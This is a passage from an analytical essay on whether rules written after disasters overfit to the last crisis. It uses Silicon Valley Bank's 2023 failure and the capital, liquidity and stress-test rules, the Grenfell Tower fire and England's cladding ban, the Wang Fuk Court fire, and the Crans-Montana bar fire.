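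The capital rule multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects the chance that the borrower won't pay. The weight is 100% for an ordinary business loan, 50% for most home mortgages, 20% for bonds guaranteed by the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and zero for Treasury bonds, which the federal government issues. A bank needs the best kind of capital, called common equity tier 1, equal to at least 4.5% of the weighted total, plus a buffer of 2.5% if it wants to pay dividends and bonuses freely. With the buffer, a $100 business loan requires $7 of capital, a $100 Fannie Mae bond requires $1.40, and a $100 Treasury bond requires nothing. A separate leverage ratio requires capital of at least 4% of all assets, regardless of weight.

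The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) guards against runs by requiring a bank to own enough assets that it can sell quickly to cover the funding it would lose in a 30-day crisis. Regulators set the share of each kind of funding that a bank must assume it would lose, such as 3% for most insured household deposits, 40% for many uninsured business deposits and 100% for most short-term loans from financial firms. A bank with $50 billion of insured household deposits and $50 billion of uninsured business deposits would assume it loses $1.5 billion of the first and $20 billion of the second, so it would need $21.5 billion in liquid assets. The Basel Committee based many of the shocks in this 30-day scenario on the crisis that began in 2007. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, covers a one-year period.

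In its yearly stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps set the bank's capital buffer. The Federal Reserve (2022) reported that large banks could absorb more than $600 billion in losses, mostly because of the capital they had built up since the crisis. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in that year's test.

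Government bonds did well under all three requirements. They need little or no capital because the issuer will almost certainly pay. They are easy to sell, so they count towards the liquidity requirement in full, or after a 15% deduction for agency bonds. They cause few losses in the stress test because a recession doesn't make the government default. But even a bond that is certain to pay $100 in ten years can lose much of its value before then if interest rates rise. Regulators set no standard capital charge for this interest-rate risk and left it mostly to supervisors' judgement.

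### How a safe bond loses a fifth of its value

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year and returns the $100 at the end. Market yields then rise to 4%. A new $100 bond now pays $4 a year, so nobody will pay $100 for the old one. Its price is the total of its payments, each divided by 1.04 once for every year the buyer has to wait. The ten interest payments are worth $12.17 and the final $100 is worth $67.56, for a total of $79.72.

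A bank that keeps the bond for ten years gets its $100 back, but each year it earns $2.50 less than it could on a new bond. Those ten shortfalls are worth $20.28 today, exactly the amount by which the price fell. The bank has lost the money whether it sells now and takes the loss at once or waits and takes it in instalments, as its depositors ask for higher interest than its bonds pay.

American accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends, and is able, to hold them until they mature. The bank has to disclose their market value in its financial statements, but a fall in that value does not reduce its reported capital. A bank records bonds it might sell earlier, called available for sale, at market value, but regulators let most banks leave the gains and losses on them out of the capital ratio. If a bank sells part of its held-to-maturity bonds, it generally has to revalue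 all of them.

Recording bonds at cost has a justification. When interest rates rise, deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank, because replacing them would cost more. This gain can make up for much of the loss on the bonds as long as the depositors stay, but if they leave, the bank loses the gain and has to sell the bonds.

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's held-to-maturity bonds had cost $91.3 billion and were worth $76.2 billion, according to *An Interaction-Aware Decision Framework for FDIC-Assisted Distressed Bank Acquisitions* (2026). The $15.1 billion loss exceeded the bank's entire common equity tier 1 capital. The first two rows of the table below come from the Federal Reserve's review. The third is an estimate that assumes tax relief would have reduced both kinds of loss in the same proportion.

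| Losses counted at the end of 2022 | Capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the rules allowed | $13.7 billion | 12.1% |
| Available-for-sale bonds only, as the rules before 2019 would have required | $11.8 billion | 10.4% |
| Available-for-sale and held-to-maturity bonds | about $0.6 billion | about 0.5% |

The stricter rules of the earlier period would still have left the bank with a comfortable ratio of 10.4%, because they too kept held-to-maturity bonds at cost. They might also have led the bank to put more bonds in that category. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, reports that 85% of the bank's securities losses were in held-to-maturity bonds. It quotes a regulator, Travis Hill, as saying the share might have been higher if capital requirements had given the bank a reason to move more bonds into the category.

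### The run of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital firms that invested in them. When interest rates were near zero and investors were generous, its clients deposited the money they had raised, and the bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review, compares the bank with other large banks, excluding the very largest, at the end of 2022.

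| Share, end of 2022 | Silicon Valley Bank | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in total assets | 35% | 58% |
| Securities in total assets | 55% | 25% |
| Uninsured deposits in total deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Common equity tier 1 capital in weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

Silicon Valley Bank looked safer than its peers by the standards of 2008, since it had fewer loans and more capital. But federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and almost all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit. Depositors who doubted the bank therefore had a good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

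During 2022 interest rates rose, start-ups raised less money, and Silicon Valley Bank's clients began to spend their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Another California bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it was closing. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the next morning the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank before most of the second day's withdrawals went through.

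Washington Mutual lost about $1.2 billion in deposits a day in 2008, so the run on Silicon Valley Bank was more than 30 times as fast. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors knew one another, shared investors and could follow the news on social media. The bank was also poorly prepared to borrow in an emergency and had not tested its access to the Fed's lending facility in 2022. According to the review, better preparation would have made the failure more orderly but probably would not have prevented it.

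The panic spread to other banks. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all failed within two months, and they were three of the four largest bank failures in American history (Metrick 2024, *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023*). The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the Fed offered banks loans against their bonds at face value so they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss.

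### Whether the rules were fighting the last war

The severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) is a deep recession in which unemployment reaches 10%, share prices fall by 55% and commercial property loses nearly 40% of its value. Short-term interest rates stay near zero, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds drops from about 1.5% to 0.75%. At that yield, the bond in the earlier example would rise to about $107. The Fed would therefore have credited a bank full of long-term bonds with a gain in their market value.

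The document also included rising rates in two places, but neither would have mattered to a bank like this one. In the baseline scenario, which follows ordinary economic forecasts, the ten-year yield rises to about 2.5%, and the example bond would fall to about $91. But the Fed sets capital requirements from the severe scenario. A third component included higher long-term rates, but it applied only to the trading positions of banks with large trading operations.

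Within months, interest rates had risen above those in the scenarios. The American Bankers Association (2022), a trade body, noted that mortgage rates had reached about 5.8% by mid-June, compared with a peak of 3.8% in the severe scenario, and that current rates were also above the baseline peaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* adds that the Fed had reduced the number of scenarios after the 2018 law.

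The Fed had reason to assume falling rates, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession and the test was meant to measure loan losses. But it could have run more than one severe scenario. Rising interest rates had already made much of the American savings and loan industry insolvent around 1980, because it had made long-term home loans at low fixed rates and had to pay its depositors more and more. Regulators had concentrated on the most recent crisis and given less weight to this older one.

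Supervisors' everyday measures had a similar weakness. They often judged the stability of smaller banks' funding by the ratio of "core" deposits to total assets. Core deposits exclude large time deposits and money that brokers bring in. Silicon Valley Bank looked stable by this measure because its large uninsured balances were mostly in ordinary accounts.

The liquidity rule addressed runs but assumed slower ones. The Fed estimated that under the full LCR the bank would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023, or some 17% of the requirement. That implies assumed net outflows of about $80 billion in 30 days, whereas the bank faced withdrawals of over $140 billion in two days. Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, says more deposits left in a single day than the rule had anticipated in a month. On the Fed's figures, this seems true only if one counts the withdrawals the bank expected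 on 10 March. Congress's Joint Economic Committee calculated that the bank would have needed an LCR of 200%, twice the full requirement, to withstand the run.

### What the exemptions removed

This counts against the rules only to the extent that they applied to Silicon Valley Bank, and many did not. The Dodd-Frank Act had imposed stricter standards on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide what to require of those between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, with the lightest requirements for the lowest category.

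Silicon Valley Bank's parent company crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021 and entered the lowest category. Its first Fed stress test was due in 2024, because tests in this category took place every other year and new entrants had time to prepare. Under the old rules, it would have been tested every year starting in 2020. The transition period resembled the grandfathering of old ferries, except that it protected a fast-growing company.

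The Federal Reserve estimates that the bank would have failed the full LCR in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio was 73% in September, 91% in December and 83% in February, below the required 100%. The bank would have passed the reduced version of the rule, which would have applied from late 2023. According to the Bretton Woods Committee, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, came to the opposite conclusion about the full rule. The Fed's estimate deserves more trust because its staff used the bank's detailed liquidity reports to supervisors, which outsiders cannot see.

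Another $14 billion of liquid assets would have met only a tenth of the withdrawals. The rule would have mattered more by forcing the bank to act earlier. The bank would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, show that it could turn its assets into cash, and probably raise money or change its mix of assets in early 2022, before its losses were so large. It would also have had to run its own stress tests with scenarios suited to its business, and rising rates were an obvious scenario for a bank with so many long-term bonds.

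The Fed qualifies this counterfactual. Silicon Valley Bank had less than $250 billion in assets, so the older rules would have subjected it to the full LCR only because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, and it might have kept that exposure below the limit. The bank would have passed two of the older tests, the net stable funding ratio and the supplementary leverage ratio.

Full coverage does not guarantee survival either. Credit Suisse was subject to the complete Basel rules and met its capital and liquidity requirements, but it still needed a rescue in the same month. The largest American banks, which also faced the full rules, gained deposits during the panic, though some depositors probably moved there because they expected the government to rescue a very large bank.

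### What supervisors knew

Supervisors noted weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in their examinations for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they only gave advice until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with the breach by changing their model's assumption about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges, contracts that would have paid out as rates rose.

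In mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Fed's board on rising interest rates and named Silicon Valley Bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". By then, supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would require the bank to correct its weaknesses, but it failed before they delivered the agreement.

The review attributes this slowness partly to a change in policy after 2018, when staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting. It acknowledges that this was not in any formal policy and that its effect is hard to judge. A separate report by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity.

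Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the Senate, argued that no complicated test was necessary because Silicon Valley Bank's public filings were enough to show that by early March 2023 it was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run. His arithmetic is sound, but hindsight makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it was. On 1 March, 23 of the 24 stock analysts who followed the bank rated its shares "buy" or "hold". The Congressional Research Service cites a study in which 10% of banks had larger unrealised losses than Silicon Valley Bank and 10% had less capital. Only 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits, so the combination of large losses and uninsured deposits was much rarer than large losses alone.

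The charge of overfitting is therefore fair for the capital rule and the severe scenario. Even without the exemptions, neither would have measured the loss that made the bank insolvent. The charge is much weaker for the liquidity rule, which was aimed at runs and would have shown that the bank was short of liquid assets a year before it failed. The rule's assumptions about how fast depositors withdraw came from slower runs, but lawmakers and the Fed had already exempted the bank from it.

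The Fed's reviewers saw that they could repeat the mistake. They warned that it is difficult to separate causes using a single event, and that reforms should be "robust and reflect not only the factors that proved pivotal". A stress test with rising interest rates would catch another bank like Silicon Valley Bank, but the next failure may have a different cause.

### Whether to count the hidden losses

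An obvious reform is to make banks count the losses on all their bonds. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, argued after the failures that capital rules should reflect banks' economic condition and not just their accounting ratios.

Li and Yang (2026), in *Held-to-Maturity Accounting*, simulate a network of banks that lend to one another and own similar bonds. When the banks suffer a loss all at once, as happens if a run forces them to sell bonds they had recorded at cost, an average of 12.03 fail. When the same total loss arrives in two parts, an average of 1.68 fail, and in three parts, 0.08. Fewer fail when the loss is split because the banks can reduce their borrowing between losses. In a real market, many banks reducing their borrowing together might push prices down further.

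In 2008, bankers commonly complained that market-value accounting forced them to write down assets that nobody wanted to buy. Counting every loss in market value would reveal trouble earlier, but it could also start runs on banks that would otherwise have survived until their bonds matured. It would also exaggerate the danger to banks whose depositors were likely to stay. The case for counting the losses is therefore strongest for banks that rely on uninsured deposits.

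### Lending outside the banks

The rules may have created a new hazard by moving lending to firms they do not cover. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and colleagues found that lenders that do not take deposits nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Banks retreated most where new regulation burdened them most. The researchers attributed about 60% of the other lenders' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

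In *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), Irani, Iyer, Meisenzahl and colleagues found a similar pattern in large corporate loans. Banks with less capital kept fewer of the loans they arranged, and firms outside the banking rules took on more, especially of the loans that required banks to hold more capital. In the 2008 crisis, loans held by firms with unstable funding were less likely to be renewed and had more volatile prices.

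In Graham and Wiener's terms, this may be a risk transfer, since it places similar losses on different people. That could be an improvement if the losses fall on investors who chose to take the risk rather than on insured depositors. But many of these lenders borrow from banks, so some of the risk returns to the banks.

The shift also changes what banks do with their deposits. Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, told American Banker that banks had more deposits than good opportunities to lend, partly because of competition from nonbank lenders, and put the rest mostly into long-term Treasury bonds and mortgages. Researchers quoted in American Banker's *Former Fed officials* also recognised that stricter liquidity requirements would push banks further from loans towards securities. Rules that favour bonds over loans can therefore reduce credit risk but increase interest-rate risk. Such rules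 explain little about Silicon Valley Bank, which was not subject to the LCR and bought its bonds because its deposits had tripled.

### The rules in late 2026

Capital requirements rose for a decade after the crisis, but regulators now plan to lower them for the largest banks. The Fed and two other agencies proposed the last part of Basel III in 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), that plan would have raised requirements by 16% for the banks affected, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the very largest. Banks campaigned hard against both. In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These would reduce requirements by about 5%, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*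 (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 中财网. Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

One argument for the new plan is that the old rules drove banks out of useful lending. In an opinion article, *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, Michelle Wiener (2026) expects the plan to bring banks back to mortgage lending, which they had sidelined. Her article is opinion, but the prediction fits the research on shadow banks.

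Regulators have also loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks, which ignores risk weights and so makes Treasury bonds costly for them to hold. Bowman said in October that banks were using the extra room to buy more Treasuries (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). These purchases help the Treasury market, but each additional long-term bond adds interest-rate risk unless the bank hedges it.

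The Fed is also changing its stress tests. In February it froze banks' stress-test buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 30 September its board voted 6 to 1 to ask for comments on the scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outside comment could help catch missed mechanisms, since a critic can now object before the test if every severe scenario has falling rates. But a bank that knows the models in advance can choose assets that do well in them, much as furniture makers treated foam to pass California's flame test. Averaging makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If one year's test calls for a buffer of 3% and the next for 6%, the bank needs only 4.5%.

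*The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024) records that Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted to reconsider how the liquidity rules treat uninsured deposits and held-to-maturity bonds. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, suggested changing how the liquidity coverage ratio treats liquid assets, so that a stricter rule would not push banks to buy even more bonds.

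The Fed is also preparing to revise the size thresholds that decide which banks face the tougher rules. Banks hope regulators will tie the thresholds to economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). Bowman has described a plan to update the dollar amounts in the Fed's own regulations every five years, because a fixed amount catches more banks as prices rise, even if they have become no riskier. Indexing the thresholds this way would be much milder than Congress's 2018 increase. If the original $50 billion threshold had grown by 5% a year from 2010, it would have been about $74 billion when Congress raised it to $250 billion, and about $81 billion in 2020, when Silicon Valley Bank passed that level.

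## 2017 to 2026: Grenfell, cladding bans and the fires that followed

England uses the height of a block of flats to decide how strict its safety rules should be, and the usual threshold is 18 metres. Ministers wrote most of the current rules after a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The tower was 67 metres tall, so the new rules clearly cover buildings like it. They do less for lower buildings and for fires that start or spread in other ways.

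### How the fire climbed the tower

Grenfell Tower was a concrete block from the 1970s. In a refurbishment finished in 2016, contractors fixed foam insulation to the outside, left a gap for ventilation, and hung aluminium panels in front. Each panel had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and drips as it burns. A square metre of that core weighs about 2.8 kg and releases about 125 megajoules when burned, nearly as much as four litres of petrol.

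Just before 1 a.m. a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. The flames escaped through gaps and plastic trim that the refurbishment had left around the window, and ignited the panels outside. Flames in the narrow cavity behind the panels can stretch to between five and ten times their normal length as they extend toward oxygen, and the foam there trapped the heat and burned as well. Barriers across the cavity should have stopped the fire from spreading, but many were missing or badly fitted. The fire reached the top in about 20 minutes. It then spread sideways along a decorative crown, and burning plastic fell and started fires lower down.

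British blocks of flats are designed to contain a fire in the flat where it starts, so firefighters normally tell people in other flats to stay put because they are safer there than on a smoky staircase. This works in most fires. It failed at Grenfell because the fire spread up the outside and back in through the windows, and smoke filled the lobbies and the only staircase. The London Fire Brigade did not withdraw the advice until 2:47 a.m., nearly two hours after the first call. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, thought commanders should have withdrawn it between 1:30 and 1:50, and that fewer people would probably have died if they had.

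### Warnings before Grenfell

Fires had spread up the outside of British blocks before Grenfell. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*, a summary by an association of councils that own housing, lists the warnings in the inquiry's final report of September 2024. Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey tower on Merseyside, caught fire in 1991. After another cladding fire at Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999, a committee of MPs repeated the concerns. In 2001 the type of cladding later used at Grenfell "burned violently" in safety tests, but the government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

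One obstacle was that the panels already met a British standard. The standard tested how fire behaved on a material's surface, and the surface of these panels was aluminium. California's furniture test had a similar fault because it tested the foam without its cover.

In July 2009 six people died at Lakanal House, a 14-storey block in south London, after fire burned through panels under the windows and spread to other floors. Emergency operators had told some of the victims to stay in their flats. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to review Approved Document B, its guidance on fire safety in buildings, and clarify the requirements for outer walls. The minister replied that he expected a new edition in 2016 or 2017, but none had appeared when Grenfell burned. The inquiry found that the government had dealt with the matter without "any sense of urgency".

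The law itself was sound. It set a goal, that outer walls should adequately resist the spread of fire, and Moore-Bick concluded that Grenfell's walls had not met it. But the industry wrongly treated following the guidance in Approved Document B as proof of compliance with the regulations, according to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Some manufacturers also misled their customers, in what the inquiry called "systematic dishonesty" (quoted in HCR Law's *Grenfell Tower, phase 2 report*, 2024). Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had passed a large fire test with the help of fire-resisting boards that it left out of its marketing.

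### What the government changed

| Measure in England | In force | Buildings covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on combustible materials in outer walls | December 2018 | New residential blocks of at least 18 m |
| Sprinklers | November 2020 | New blocks of flats above 11 m |
| Ban on panels with a polyethylene core | December 2022 | New work on buildings of any height |
| Building Safety Act's approval and management rules | In stages from 2022 | Residential blocks of at least 18 m or seven storeys |
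| Evacuation plans for residents who need help | April 2026 | The same blocks, and some above 11 m |
| Second staircase | 30 September 2026 | New residential blocks of at least 18 m |

The height is measured from the ground to the floor of the top storey. The 2018 ban also covers refurbishment, but it did not require owners to remove cladding from existing buildings. It allows only materials in the top two European fire classes, apart from listed exceptions such as seals and window frames. A panel core in the second class can release at most 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram, compared with about 46 for polyethylene.

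Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the regulations for the government, recommended in May 2018 that builders and owners should have to show that their buildings were safe. She did not recommend a ban, but ministers decided to impose one as well as adopt her approach, which became the Building Safety Act 2022. A new regulator must approve a tall block before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. Whoever is responsible for an occupied block must write a safety case, which identifies the risks of fire and structural failure and explains how they are controlled.

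The regulator's checks slowed construction. In 2025 the regulator often took several times its 12-week target to approve a new block. Repairs needed approval too, so some residents waited longer for builders to remove dangerous cladding, the risk the system was supposed to reduce.

The repair programme is still unfinished nine years after the fire. MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), the housing ministry's monthly count, lists 4,697 residential buildings of at least 11 metres with unsafe cladding at the end of July, 228 more than a month earlier. The ministry estimates that this is 64% to 81% of the buildings its programmes will have to repair. The total would then be about 5,800 to 7,300, with 1,100 to 2,600 buildings not yet on the list.

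In November 2024 the National Audit Office estimated the total cost at £16.6 billion, with a range of £12.6 billion to £22.4 billion. The office assumed 9,000 to 12,000 buildings, or roughly £1.4 million to £1.8 million each. The cost may therefore fall if the ministry's lower count is right. Taxpayers, developers and landlords share the cost, and a levy on new housing has contributed since October 2026.

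### What the height thresholds leave out

It makes sense to be stricter with tall buildings, because fire engines' ladders reach the lower floors and people who live there have fewer stairs to go down. Height is also easy to check. But the danger does not suddenly increase at 18 metres. In November 2019 fire spread quickly over the plastic laminate cladding of the Cube, a student residence in Bolton whose top floor was just under that height. Two months earlier, all 23 flats in Richmond House, a four-storey timber-framed block in south-west London, had been destroyed by a fire which spread through cavities where barriers were missing or defective.

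Everyone escaped from both buildings, which supports the thresholds to some extent, but most of the residents could walk out. A four-storey care home may be more dangerous than a ten-storey block of flats, because many of its residents cannot leave without help. The inquiry's final report recommended an urgent review of the Act's definition of a higher-risk building because, in the inquiry's view, a building's use and its residents' vulnerability matter more than its height. Since March 2025 the government has required sprinklers in new care homes of any height, which goes some way in this direction.

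### Whether cladding crowded out other defects

Inspectors who took cladding off often found other faults behind it or inside the building, such as missing cavity barriers, poor fire doors and unsealed holes between flats. Fire Safety Matters' *MHCLG issues building remediation statistics* reports on 2,026 buildings with life-threatening fire defects that developers had promised to repair or pay for. Unsafe cladding was present on 1,527 of them, and the remaining 499, about a quarter, had only other kinds of defects. Work had finished at 516 of the 2,026.

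The government's main funds paid to replace cladding and did little for other defects. The 2022 Act protects most leaseholders from the cost of replacing cladding, but some can still be billed up to £10,000, or £15,000 in London, for other defects. A block could therefore get safe new cladding but keep faulty fire doors that would let smoke into its staircase.

There is a good case for starting with cladding, because a bad door usually endangers one corridor, while a burning outer wall can breach every fire-resisting flat in the building at once, as it did at Grenfell. The developers' contracts and the safety cases also cover defects of every kind, so the charge of overfitting applies more to the government's spending than to the Act. But cladding and door defects interact, since the smoke that killed people at Grenfell had to get through doors and lobbies to reach the stairs.

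### What the ban did to timber building

The 2018 ban covers the structure of an outer wall as well as its cladding. This ruled out cross-laminated timber, thick panels of boards glued in alternating directions, for the outer walls of tall housing. Architects in London had used it for blocks of nine and ten storeys, partly because making concrete and steel releases a lot of carbon dioxide. Developers in England largely stopped building tall timber housing after 2018 but continued to build timber offices, which the ban did not cover. Insurers were wary of timber too, so the ban may not be the only reason.

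Grenfell had no timber structure. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the ban's effect on timber construction looks like a risk transformation, with a lower fire risk for residents and slightly more climate damage for everyone else. The ban also unintentionally covered blinds, shutters and awnings, until the High Court struck out that part in 2019 because the government had not consulted properly about them.

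But timber does burn. Thick panels char at a fairly predictable rate of about 0.65 mm a minute, or 4 cm an hour, which engineers can allow for. If the glue fails, however, the charred layer can drop off and expose fresh wood. The best argument for a blunt ban is that some companies cheated under the more flexible rules before Grenfell, which let them justify a combustible wall by testing it or by writing a report based on other tests. A rule that names the permitted classes of material is much harder to cheat. A separate route for timber, with tests run by someone other than the seller, might keep most of the benefit at a lower cost.

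### Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, a fire destroyed seven of the eight towers at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Hong Kong, and killed 168 people. Contractors renovating the estate had wrapped the towers, each more than 30 storeys high, in bamboo scaffolding and plastic netting, and had covered many windows with polystyrene foam boards.

*‘It could send several hundred people to their deaths’* (Apps, 2026), a journalist's account of the inquiry's report, reconstructs the Hong Kong fire from cameras and witnesses. Smoke appeared at 2:33 p.m. near a low roof covered in paper and cardboard. At about 2:58 the flames reached the netting and ran up an alcove in the side of the building to the roof, climbing more than 80 metres in under a minute. The Grenfell fire took nearly 20 minutes to climb about 50 metres. Apps gives a top speed of 10 metres a second for the Hong Kong fire, against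 eight metres a minute at Grenfell, though these may not be comparable measurements.

The independent committee's report, published on 29 October 2026, found that a lit cigarette had probably started the fire, according to *HKSAR housing chief resigns over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The committee blamed human error and unsafe materials, including netting without fire retardant, for the speed of the fire and the number of deaths. It also faulted four government bodies and made 120 recommendations.

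Much of this violated existing rules. China Daily (2026) reported from the hearings that police found more than 80 cases of illegal smoking recorded in the main contractor's chat groups. After typhoons damaged the original nets, the contractor told a subcontractor to buy cheaper ones that were not fire-retardant. Workers had also blocked escape routes and disabled fire systems, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into ‘preventable’ deadly fire* (2026).

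Officials soon pointed to the bamboo scaffolding as a cause. Global Voices' *Critics say Hong Kong fire was due to negligence, not scaffolding* (2025), an opinion piece from the week after the fire, argued that this distracted from corrupt contracts and ignored complaints. Residents had questioned the netting for months, but the Labour Department had accepted a certificate from the contractor. The article also warned that metal scaffolding would push small firms out of the market, because it needs more capital, storage and lifting equipment. The government had begun to favour metal before the fire. In March 2025 it asked for metal scaffolding in at least half of its new public building contracts, mainly to protect workers.

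Later evidence partly vindicated the officials. Richard Yuen, a fire engineer, testified that the netting and polystyrene largely drove the fire upwards (RTHK's *'Scaffolding materials fuelled rapid fire spread'* (2026)). But the committee's lawyers relied on evidence that the heated bamboo had given off flammable gas, which strengthened the fire and helped it climb. They recommended exploring a move away from both bamboo and combustible wraps, as Ma (2026) reports in *Tai Po fire inquiry panel calls for bamboo scaffolding to be phased out*. Ma adds that experts and firefighters had warned that metal scaffolding can also be dangerous because intense heat may deform it. The bamboo therefore contributed to the fire, but a rule against bamboo alone would have left the netting and polystyrene in place.

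No specific provision covered the use of the foam boards as temporary window protection, according to written evidence from a government surveyor (China Daily, 2026). Experts from Hong Kong Polytechnic University told the hearings that the city's regulations deal mostly with fires that start inside a building (Wong (2026), in *Wang Fuk Court fire result of ‘systemic failure’ in policy*). Hong Kong's worst fire of the 1990s was of that kind. It spread up the lift shafts of the Garley Building, an office block also under renovation, in 1996 and killed 41 people. An expert compared the Wang Fuk Court fire with the Garley and Grenfell fires and said it was new only in its size (Wong (2026), in *Wang Fuk Court blaze not first of its kind, ‘except in magnitude’*).

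A safety rule also led to a hazard at the estate. Hong Kong law prohibits workers from climbing on scaffolding. A Labour Department officer testified that contractors had therefore put movable boards in the emergency staircases so that workers could step in and out (South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong’s Tai Po fire tragedy*). The boards replaced fireproof windows. Apps writes that these openings let smoke into both staircases almost at once. England's new requirement for a second staircase would not help in a building where smoke can enter both. The rule against climbing may still prevent more deaths among workers than the openings caused among residents, but fire-resisting doors would have protected both groups.

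The first reforms were aimed at cheating. In December 2025 the Buildings Department introduced a system for sampling scaffold nets, China Daily (2025) reported. After the committee's report, the government promised to outlaw bid-rigging, overhaul the complaints system and set up a bureau to support building maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong reveals findings of probe into deadly residential fire* (2026). These measures would also help against other kinds of bad building work. The committee heard that a rule closer to the English ban, allowing only incombustible materials in renovation, was unrealistic and would push up costs (Wong (2026), in *Reducing fire risk to zero would cost huge amount*).

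In response to the Wang Fuk Court fire in Hong Kong, Singapore will require builders to take down timber scaffolds within three months, starting in January 2027, and plans to require fire-retardant netting (Liew (2026), in *Singapore tightens scaffold rules to reduce fire risk*). Fire climbed the outside of both Grenfell and Wang Fuk Court, but the English ban would not have applied at Wang Fuk Court even if Hong Kong had copied it word for word, because it covers materials that become part of a wall and not temporary sheeting around it.

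### Crans-Montana

Early on 1 January 2026 a fire in the basement of Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana, killed more than 40 people, many of them teenagers. Investigators' first explanation was that sparklers on champagne bottles had set fire to soundproofing foam on the ceiling. The crowd had to escape up a narrow staircase.

The Swiss bar fire closely resembled earlier ones. Fireworks or sparklers had also ignited ceilings or soundproofing at The Station in 2003, at the Kiss nightclub in Brazil in 2013, where 242 people died, and at clubs in Bucharest in 2015 and Kočani, North Macedonia, in March 2025. Like the Cocoanut Grove's lounge, the bar was a crowded basement with flammable material overhead.

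The criminal investigation could take several more years, according to The Standard's *Ten months in, the sprawling probe into Swiss fire disaster*, and no court has yet decided who was responsible. By July 2026 prosecutors had charged 15 people, all with negligent homicide, negligent injury and causing a fire by negligence. The fifteenth had headed the local fire commission when the owners took over the bar in 2015 and carried out major works (La Télé's *Crans-Montana : 15e inculpation confirmée liée au Constellation* (2026)). Nobody made a full safety inspection before the bar opened that year, and later checks had gaps, especially in the basement (Michoud (2026), in *Crans-Montana*). The municipality has admitted that it did not inspect the bar from 2020 to 2025, although the rules called for yearly checks. Messages from 2019 suggest that the owners knew sparklers could set the bar on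 fire (Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026)).

Within a week of the fire, the municipality banned fireworks and sparklers inside its bars and clubs. The ban is narrow, but five fires in five countries are evidence for it, it costs almost nothing, and it works from the first night. But it leaves the foam on the ceiling, where a faulty lamp or a cigarette lighter could start the same kind of fire. An inspector who ordered the owners to remove the foam would have dealt with all of these ignition sources, and the existing rules already provided for the inspection.

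## The case for and against writing rules after a disaster

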